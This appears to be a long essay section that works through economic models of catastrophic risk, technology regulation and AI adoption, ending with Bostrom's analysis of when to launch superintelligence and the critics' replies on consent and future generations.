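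Modified genes spread, and modified canola grows along roadsides in North Dakota, but a gene can spread without doing global harm. Conventional breeding can also make crops dangerously uniform. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared a trait that breeders had introduced without genetic engineering. Seed companies switched to other varieties, and the harvest soon recovered. The case supports the worry about uniformity, but not the claim that genetic modification is uniquely dangerous or that such damage must be permanent.

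Caution about modified crops can also lead to deaths. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

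The estimate assumes that the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. But early versions contained little beta-carotene and some later ones had disappointing yields, so excessive caution caused only part of the delay. Taleb and his co-authors reject the whole comparison, likening the use of modified crops against hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they prefer other remedies. Vitamin supplements exist, but they don't reach every child.

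Even on the full estimate, a tiny chance of ruin would justify the delay. If everyone alive has an average of 40 years left, human extinction would destroy about 320 billion life years, without counting future generations. A decade of Golden Rice in India would be worth the risk only if its chance of causing extinction was below about 1 in 230,000. It is hard to see how beta-carotene in rice grains could pose a risk close to that, so the case for approving this crop looks strong. The answer could well be different for a modified organism designed to spread through the wild.

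### Several catastrophes at once

A government that tried to prevent every possible catastrophe would soon run out of money. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a government can choose the wrong set of precautions even if each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

Suppose a society faces several independent catastrophes of the same kind. Preventing any one of them would be worth a permanent 12% of consumption and would cost 10%, so each project looks worthwhile. But preventing one makes people richer on average in the future, so anything else they save for that future is worth less to them, and paying for it leaves them with less to spend now. With Martin and Pindyck's formula and the same utility function as in the table above, preventing a second catastrophe is worth 10.7% of what remains, and a third only 9.7%. Since each still costs 10%, the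 society should prevent two and live with the risk of the others.

This matters most for precautions that cost a large share of income. Small precautions hardly affect each other, so a government can judge them separately. But anyone who uses the dismal theorem to justify giving up a third of consumption for the climate has to consider how much would be left for preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

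### Extreme risks in US regulation

U.S. federal agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, following White House guidance called Circular A-4. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins proposed adding instructions to the circular for catastrophic risks, including those from pandemics and AI. He rejects the precautionary principle and would keep benefit-cost analysis, with a written justification to support the numbers.

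One of his reasons is that precaution gives officials too little guidance. No policy can rule out a disastrous pandemic, so an official who looks only at the worst possible result has no way to choose between vaccines, surveillance and safer laboratories.

He answers the objection that the probabilities are unknown with the familiar reply that every decision implies some view of the odds, even the decision to take the subway despite the risk of a terrorist attack. This is only partly convincing, because someone who takes the subway shows that she thinks the risk is below some level, but not what she thinks it is. Likewise, an official who permits a new technology reveals only that he puts the risk below the break-even probability, if he is judging by expected value at all.

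Yet Phillips-Robins doesn't trust the numbers completely. Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a loss of $600 million, so anyone who can invent a frightening story could block a useful project. Phillips-Robins argues that the more extraordinary the claimed effect, the more likely it is that someone has made a mistake. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives therefore needs much better evidence than a claim that it will save ten.

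He therefore wants agencies to include fat tails in their calculations instead of ignoring every risk below some fixed probability. When the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, they should also explain in words why the danger is plausible and why the policy would reduce it. This is a reasonable check on doubtful numbers, but it leaves officials enough discretion that two agencies with the same figures could reach different decisions. The White House revised Circular A-4 in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

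## Adopting a transformative technology: waiting in order to learn

A regulator who postpones a decision may know more when she makes it. This matters most if she could not undo an early mistake. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that even someone who cares only about expected value has a reason to delay an irreversible step, such as damming a wild river, if they expect to learn more. Waiting lets them act on what they learn, and a simple comparison of averages leaves out the value of that chance.

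### A release that cannot be undone

Suppose a new technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and a loss of 30 in each if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 20%, and everyone will know the truth after the first period, whether or not anyone has used the technology. For a single period, release is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If the regulator can't undo the release, releasing now is worth 4 over the two periods. If she waits, she gains nothing in the first period, but in the second she releases the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

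By waiting, she gives up the 2 she could have expected from the first period but raises the expected value of the second from 2 to 8. This gain of 6 is the option value. If her only choices were to release now or never, she should release whenever the chance of harm is below 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%. If she can also wait, she should release immediately only when the chance is below one in seven, or about 14%.

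Now suppose the regulator can withdraw the technology after the first period. Releasing it now is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, which is better than waiting. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay only when she can't undo the release, such as when a model's weights are published.

Waiting has option value only if what is learned in the meantime could change the later decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies this reasoning to companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that not every decision made in stages meets this condition. A regulator who will approve the technology next year whatever the tests show gives up 2 by waiting and gains nothing.

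### When only use reveals the harm

Some harms appear only when people use the technology. If the harm is of this kind, a regulator who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth only 2.

She could instead release the technology to 10% of users, which is worth 0.2 in the first period. If the trial reveals whether the technology is safe, she can release it to everyone else in the second period if it is, which has an expected value of 8. If it is harmful and the first users cannot give it up, they lose another 3, and the 20% chance of this lowers the expected value by 0.6. The trial is therefore worth 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6.

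| What reveals harm | Can users go back? | Release now | Wait | 10% trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No | 4 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Time | Yes | 10 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Use | No | 4 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Use | Yes | 10 | 2 | 8.2 |

The figures for the trial apply only if it is certain to reveal any harm. If harm can be discovered only through use and users can't go back, a trial with a probability q of revealing any harm is worth 2.2 + 5.4q, which is better than an immediate full release only if q is more than one third. A small trial might well show that a system gives dangerous medical advice, but it could easily miss a harm that arises only when a whole country depends on the system.

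### Gradual adoption across an economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the case where the harm becomes known over time, in an economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Sectors using it when the disaster strikes suffer damage in proportion to its productivity, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. Only some of these sectors can return to the old technology. For example, schools may be unable to stop students from using chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

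Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes a social planner, who weighs the benefits and harms to everyone, more confident that it isn't. In the paper's numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that a disaster is still to come then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40.

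A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to go back:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the productivity of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The brackets contain the value of the old technology's future output, which a stuck sector gives up, plus the amount by which all future damage (δ) exceeds what the new technology produces. The discount rate ρ converts future amounts into present ones.

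If every sector adopted the technology at once, a disaster would trap many of them. The planner therefore starts with the sectors that have the least potential damage and adds others as her confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up later because expected damage is proportional to μ. Each time μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much excess damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the affected sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology. Under these assumptions, if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40 years.

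The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so she does not need a precautionary rule to justify the delay.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

A better technology can justify slower adoption overall. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The first sectors adopt it sooner, after about 9 years, because it overtakes the old technology more quickly. But after 40 years, only about 30% of sectors should be using it, compared with 78% for the slower-growing technology.

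One reason is that the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity. The other is that faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. A sector stuck with a harmful technology, however, suffers growing damage forever. If the damage starts at 1 a year, its present value is about 71 when it grows by 2.6% a year and 500 when it grows by 3.8%. Tomasik made a similar case for caution about nanotechnology.

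The result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster progress should speed up adoption. The second reason also depends heavily on the assumption that a stuck sector never escapes. If it escaped after ten years, the present values would be 9.3 and 9.9, and the growth rate would hardly matter. Some uses of AI will plausibly be hard to give up for a decade, but it is much less clear that people could never give them up.

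### Why firms adopt too early

Firms reason as the planner does but count only the damage they bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the social damage. If the damage to society is four times a sector's output, the firm counts it as twice the output. With the slower-growing technology, this firm would adopt after about 29 years, while the planner would have it wait about 40.

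Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first. A regulator could correct this by taxing each sector separately, at a rate equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. But setting these taxes requires detailed knowledge of every sector, and a single tax on all sectors would delay adoption without changing the order. The regulator could instead let firms in low-damage sectors adopt freely and ban the technology elsewhere until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox", though in EU law the phrase refers to testing in a controlled environment. They prove that some version of their sandbox is always better than no regulation.

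Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less optimistic about taxes, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. A developer who is sure his system is safe, for instance, expects to pay almost nothing under a tax on the harm it causes. The paper proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society.

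### The case for learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that time alone reveals harm. In the numerical example with slower growth, nobody uses the new technology for 18 years, yet the planner becomes steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman had already argued that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that society might learn more from early adoption, and leave this question for later work.

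Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use. To keep the model simple, he assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of users who have adopted the technology, so if 30% have adopted it, the chance is 30%.

When users can go back, this favours releasing the technology to everyone at once. In the two-period example, releasing it to a share x of users is worth 2 + 8x, which is highest when x is 1. A regulator may release it to everyone even when they expect a loss in the first period. If the chance of harm is 30%, the first period is worth −2, but the regulator learns whether the technology is safe, so the second is worth 7. Immediate release is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm with this learning, compared with 25% without it.

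When users cannot go back, releasing the technology to a share x is worth

2 + 8x − 6x².

This reaches its maximum of about 4.7 when x is two thirds. A regulator who could never learn would release the technology to everyone, so the prospect of learning makes a regulator more cautious here. But it can also make a pessimistic regulator less cautious. If the chance of harm is 28%, a regulator who could never learn would not release the technology, but one who can learn from its use should release it to about 43% of users.

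On this assumption, the 10% trial is worth about 2.7 instead of 7.6, because it has only a 10% chance of detecting the harm. The best trial size therefore depends on how much a small trial can reveal. Gans's newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, which makes sense if small experiments reveal more than they do in his simple model.

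Lab learning works best when a product behaves much the same in tests and in ordinary use, as many drugs do. It is less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short test but changes behaviour once many people use it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. For example, generative AI may make school assessment harder and discourage students at first, but later offer them new ways of learning.

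The argument for early adoption is strongest if the first signs of harm are mild and the regulator can respond to them. If the first sign is a catastrophe, users learn about the danger too late. Harms that only widespread use reveals may also be the hardest to reverse, because by then people have reorganized their work or schools around the technology.

A regulator can also prepare for harm, for example by investing in cybersecurity. If this cuts the loss in the two-period example from 30 to 15, the value of one period of release rises from 2 to 5. Knowing the truth before the second period is then worth 3 instead of 6. Gans regards such preparation as a substitute for learning by use, because society has less need to learn about the harm through an early release when it can better limit the damage.

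### A limit that works however firms learn

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator overseeing a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything at all. She also can't rely on its reports, because the firm would develop the technology further than she would even if both had the same evidence. It may ignore some of the harm to others or receive an unusually large share of the benefits.

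The regulator can set a tax or subsidy for each level of development. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the scheme with the best guaranteed expected value across all the ways the firm might learn. This resembles maximin, but the regulator applies it only to the firm's learning and still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful.

The best scheme combines a fixed fee with a hard limit, or quota, on development. The limit could apply to the size of an AI model or to the number of users. If development simply advances with time, the limit becomes a deadline.

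Suppose a firm can develop a technology to any level l between 0 and 10. Each unit brings the firm a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful. The public gains and loses the same amounts, but if the technology is harmful it also suffers an extra loss of 0.2 × l². With a 20% chance of harm, the expected values are

Firm: 0.2l

Public: 0.2l − 0.04l²

Together: 0.4l − 0.04l².

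The total is highest at level 5, so the regulator sets the limit there. She charges a fee of 1, which is all the profit the firm can expect if it learns nothing. Including the fee, the public can expect to gain at least 1. Without regulation, the firm would go to level 10 unless it learned something discouraging, and the public would lose 2 on average.

The tax is the same however far the firm goes, so it does not affect the firm's decision to stop early. If bad news persuades the firm to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A per-unit tax or subsidy could make them disagree about when to stop.

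The firm's wish to continue is less informative. At level 5, it wants to continue if it thinks the chance of harm is below 25%, but the public benefits only if the chance is below about 17%. A firm that puts the chance at 20% and one that puts it at 5% will both ask to continue, and the regulator can't tell them apart. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for confidence that is enough for the firm but not for the regulator.

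Weak optimism is especially dangerous when harm is rare and sudden, as with an engineered pandemic. As long as no disaster happens, the firm becomes just confident enough to take the next step. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the public's expected loss can then grow without bound as the highest possible level of development rises. A hard limit or a tax that rises steeply enough prevents this, but a constant tax on each unit does not always do so.

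The limit gives up benefits if the firm discovers that the technology is safe. In the example, stopping at level 5 forgoes five further units, each worth 1 to the firm and 1 to the public. The regulator can reduce this loss by learning for herself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that she should raise the limit as she becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lower it as she becomes more worried. She should respond only to her own evidence and ignore the firm's confidence. At each level, she weighs what she would learn from further development against the added risk.

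If she expects to learn nothing more, the limit in the example rises to 7.8 when her estimate of the chance of harm falls from 20% to 18%, and drops to 2.7 when her estimate rises to 22%. The scheme therefore protects her against not knowing what the firm will learn, but not against errors in her own estimate. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that regulators need expertise, and these figures suggest they need a lot of it.

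*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) extends this approach to firms that learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. Firms that learn through use risk irreversibly expanding a dangerous technology, but waiting delays the gains from a safe one.

### When the regulator overestimates the danger

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask in *Dark Speculation* what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. They point out that the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model must have some idea of the damage before anyone adopts the technology, although the model does not explain how she could get one.

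Overestimating a risk does more damage when only use can reveal the truth than when time alone can. In the two-period example, suppose users can't go back, the true chance of harm is 2%, and the regulator believes it is 70%. If time reveals the truth, she waits when she should have released the technology, which reduces its expected value from 18.4 to 9.8. If only use reveals the truth, she would approve the 10% trial only if she thought the chance of harm was below about 65%, so she refuses it and never finds out that she was wrong. A regulator who underestimates the risk will probably discover her mistake when people are harmed, but one who blocks all use may never discover hers, because nobody sees the benefits people have missed, as with drugs that never reach patients.

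Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group, such as insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government's terrorism insurance programme has already done something similar by asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The insurers do not write the scenario, so they have less reason to exaggerate it.

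Carpenter and colleagues find that false alarms are more likely early in this process, when the analysts have examined few scenarios. An estimate that is too high by 1,000 raises the average of two scenarios by 500, but the average of fifty by only 20. Carpenter and colleagues take no position on whether current warnings about AI are exaggerated. Their method also guards against underestimating how often new kinds of disaster occur, which analysts will do if they consider only disasters that have already happened.

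Separating the underwriters from the scenario writers helps only if the underwriters judge the scenarios better than the writers do. Insurers usually improve their estimates by comparing them with actual claims, which they cannot do for an unprecedented AI disaster. Carpenter and colleagues also leave the benefits of AI out of their model, so a regulator who used their method to correct her estimate of the danger would still need to estimate separately what people lose during a delay.

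## Launching superintelligence: how much risk would be worth taking?

Some people expect far more from *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, than from a new drug or crop. It might cure most diseases and stop people from ageing, or it might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching it would be in the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Although he has warned about human extinction for decades, he rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

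### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

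(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This is the same break-even formula as in the release example, but the ratio of gain to loss is very different. In that example, the harm from a catastrophe was 99 times the benefit of a success. Here, a person could gain 1,360 years or lose 40, so the gain is 34 times the loss.

The limit falls quickly if the gain is smaller. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, people should accept a risk of up to 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom has said that he does not consider a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and it leaves out who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the tenth.

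### How long to wait for a safer launch

A developer could also delay the launch and use the time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a yearly death rate of 2.5% until the launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year.

Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have given them an 80% chance of survival, so the delay also lowers the average person's chance of survival by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

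In general, the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The initial risk affects only how long it takes to reach this level.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
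|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's table prints 14.3 years where the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4.)

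Launching early is better when progress in reducing the risk is either very fast or very slow. If the risk falls by 99% a year, a few months of work remove most of it. If it falls by 0.1% a year, a 20% risk is still 19.8% after ten years, and more than a fifth of the people waiting have died. Long delays are worthwhile only if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

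Progress is unlikely to be steady, though. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built the system, when they can finally test it directly. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for the next five. An initial risk of 20% falls to about 14% after the first 3.6 months and to about 10% a year later. Further waiting would lower it by only about half a percentage point a year, so the developer should launch after 1.3 years. Testing during the pause also has option value if the developer is willing to extend the pause after a bad result.

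If the developer could immediately build a system that would normally take five years, Bostrom's model favours doing so and then pausing for the same 1.3 years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the burst of progress at the end, which nobody has yet observed for a system of this kind.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then changes how much future years count. These are the best delays if the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

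| Assumption | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting future years greatly lowers the risk worth accepting when the choice is between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today and one of 40 years about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best delay, because people who die waiting mostly lose years far in the future, which count for little.

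However, discounting can shorten the delay if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. With an initial risk of 50% and life twice as good afterwards, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% cuts the delay from 7.7 years to 6.7. If life becomes longer but no better, the same change lengthens the delay from 10.4 years to 11.3.

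People are more cautious about gambling for a longer life if each additional year is worth less to them than the last. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a utility function from health economics under which a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much, which is too little to justify the coin toss. But the value of additional years declines slowly under this function, so 1,400 years are still worth almost 14 times as much as 40. Someone who thought a few centuries were enough would be much more cautious.

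### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the timing model, with a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them cannot wait for better odds. The argument depends on them sharing in the benefits. If new medicine reached only the rich for several decades, the poor would take the same risk for a much smaller gain.

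It also matters who counts as worst off. Some people think dying before about 70 is tragic but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the young have the most to lose, and the launch should come later. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weak evidence of how much anyone would value a tenth century of life.

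### Economic growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones first considers gains in wealth rather than longer life. He imagines that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction in each year that it is used. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it, and that each doubling of consumption is worth the same (logarithmic utility). A year of growth then adds about 0.1 to utility, while the risk lowers expected utility by 0.06, so people should use AI. As they get richer, each year of growth still adds 0.1, but they have more to lose. After 40 years, a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and the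 risk cancels out the gain from growth. Consumption would by then be about 55 times as high as at the start, whereas American income per person only doubled over the past 40 years, according to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business. But the chance that AI would have killed everyone by then is about one in three.

The answer changes completely if utility flattens faster. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, utility in this example is

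7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption compared with today. It starts at 6 and never reaches 7, however rich people become. They should then stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of about 4%. Even if AI offered unlimited wealth immediately, they should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction. Jones calls the logarithmic models "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk" and those with a γ of 2 or more quite conservative. He doesn't claim to know which is right, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely.

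Longer lives can restore the case for taking large risks. Someone with a γ of 2 gains little from a tenth car, but a second lifetime may be worth as much to her as the first. If AI doubled people's lifespans without changing their incomes, someone who counted all years equally should accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones finds that people should tolerate a much higher extinction risk if AI also reduces mortality. His results are compatible with Bostrom's because centuries of healthy life could justify a lot of risk even if utility flattens so quickly that wealth alone justifies little.

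In Jones's model, the yearly risk never changes, so people gain no safety by pausing first. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress during a pause and economic growth without AI, both of which give people more reason to wait.

### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* perspective in his paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective would also count everyone who might live later, and he leaves that analysis for future work. He says that his results do not support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could come too early, move research to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

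Bostrom knows that taking the impersonal perspective could greatly change the conclusion. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose a successful civilization would last a billion years. Starting it a million years late would lose 0.1% of its total value, so reducing the chance of extinction by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points would justify the delay. In the timing model, everyone now alive would die during a delay that long. Their deaths are a loss from the impersonal perspective too, but a tiny one compared with the lives that could follow.

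This argument assumes that humanity survives the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys civilization first. Binder's rule is to keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of such a catastrophe.

Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that a successful launch would end them. If the risk from superintelligence is 20% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 4.7%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

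The 29-year wait comes from almost the same calculation as Bostrom's eight months. The main difference is the danger of waiting, which is about 2.5% a year for an average person but only 0.1% a year for humanity in this example. Binder worries that people who care mostly about their own survival would take much larger gambles than humanity should. If so, better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, because they could persuade such people to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

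People can give weight to both their own lives and future generations. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. A modest concern for the future has a large effect because the first years of delay beyond the selfish optimum reduce each person's life expectancy very little.

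### Consent to a shared risk

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, and he observes that almost no one has more influence over whether he lives to 65 than Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

His remark points to a weakness in the comparison with surgery. A patient decides whether to risk his own life, but a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would refuse the risk. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection. One wrote that Bostrom's analysis lets a planner set the date of the operation and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyze the risks. He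 also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which changes would serve people's interests.

That is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it does not give anyone permission to act on the results. No launch date suits both people in the earlier example, who have eight and 60 years left. If the launch happens now, the younger one faces a 50% risk when she would have preferred to wait until it was 13%. If it happens when she prefers, the older one has about an 80% chance of dying first.

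A supporter of an early launch can say that waiting also imposes deaths on people who did not agree to it. This argument has some force, especially if a government has banned the technology that would have saved them. But most people see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them, and a failed launch would kill people who were in no immediate danger. Expected life-years do not capture this difference. It seems reasonable to require much broader agreement for a launch than for a delay, unless the delay is likely to become permanent.

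### What people value besides years of life

Other critics accept Bostrom's focus on existing people but think he leaves out much of what those people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, and they want humanity to continue. Some also want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, since few understand the technology they use now. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue matters, but said it belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. This last answer is less convincing, because if people now alive would give up years of their own lives to keep humanity going, even a person-affecting calculation should count their wish.

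The life-year calculation doesn't account for whether humanity survives. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people at random would then be equivalent to one with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because each person has a 3% chance of survival either way. But few people would be indifferent between them, since the first leaves more than 200 million people to rebuild and the second will probably end human history.

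Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought a purely person-affecting analysis was a poor guide to public decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom had already told another critic that he did not endorse the perspective as a complete ethical view, though it might be part of a better one. He answered Habryka that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

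Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but he denied that they are indifferent to extinction. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Low birth rates are weak evidence of indifference to extinction, because a person can want humanity to continue without wanting more children. Habryka seems closer to right, although nobody has measured how many years of life people would really give up.

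Some outcomes may also be worse than death. One commenter feared that the people who controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure led to a life as long as the one success would bring, but as bad as that one would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Several commenters asked why superintelligence was needed to extend life, when researchers could work on ageing directly or preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer. In the scenario with fast early progress and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary medicine has already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. But he pointed out that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly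 anyone chooses preservation.

### How much the decision rule matters

Bostrom, Jones and Binder all maximize expected value or expected utility. Replacing that rule with a more cautious one often changes the answer less than changing what goes into the calculation. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk depends on the assumptions as follows:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
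|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Extra life has diminishing value, as in Bostrom's function | 93% |
| The chance of success is squared, as in Buchak's example | 83% |
| Future years are discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| A successful launch raises life expectancy only to 60 years | 33% |

The third row uses the same cautious weighting that led the developer in the release example to wait. Here, it still permits an 83% risk of killing everyone, because the possible gain is so large. Cubing the chance of success would lower the limit only to 69%. Discounting lowers it much further, even without any special aversion to risk.

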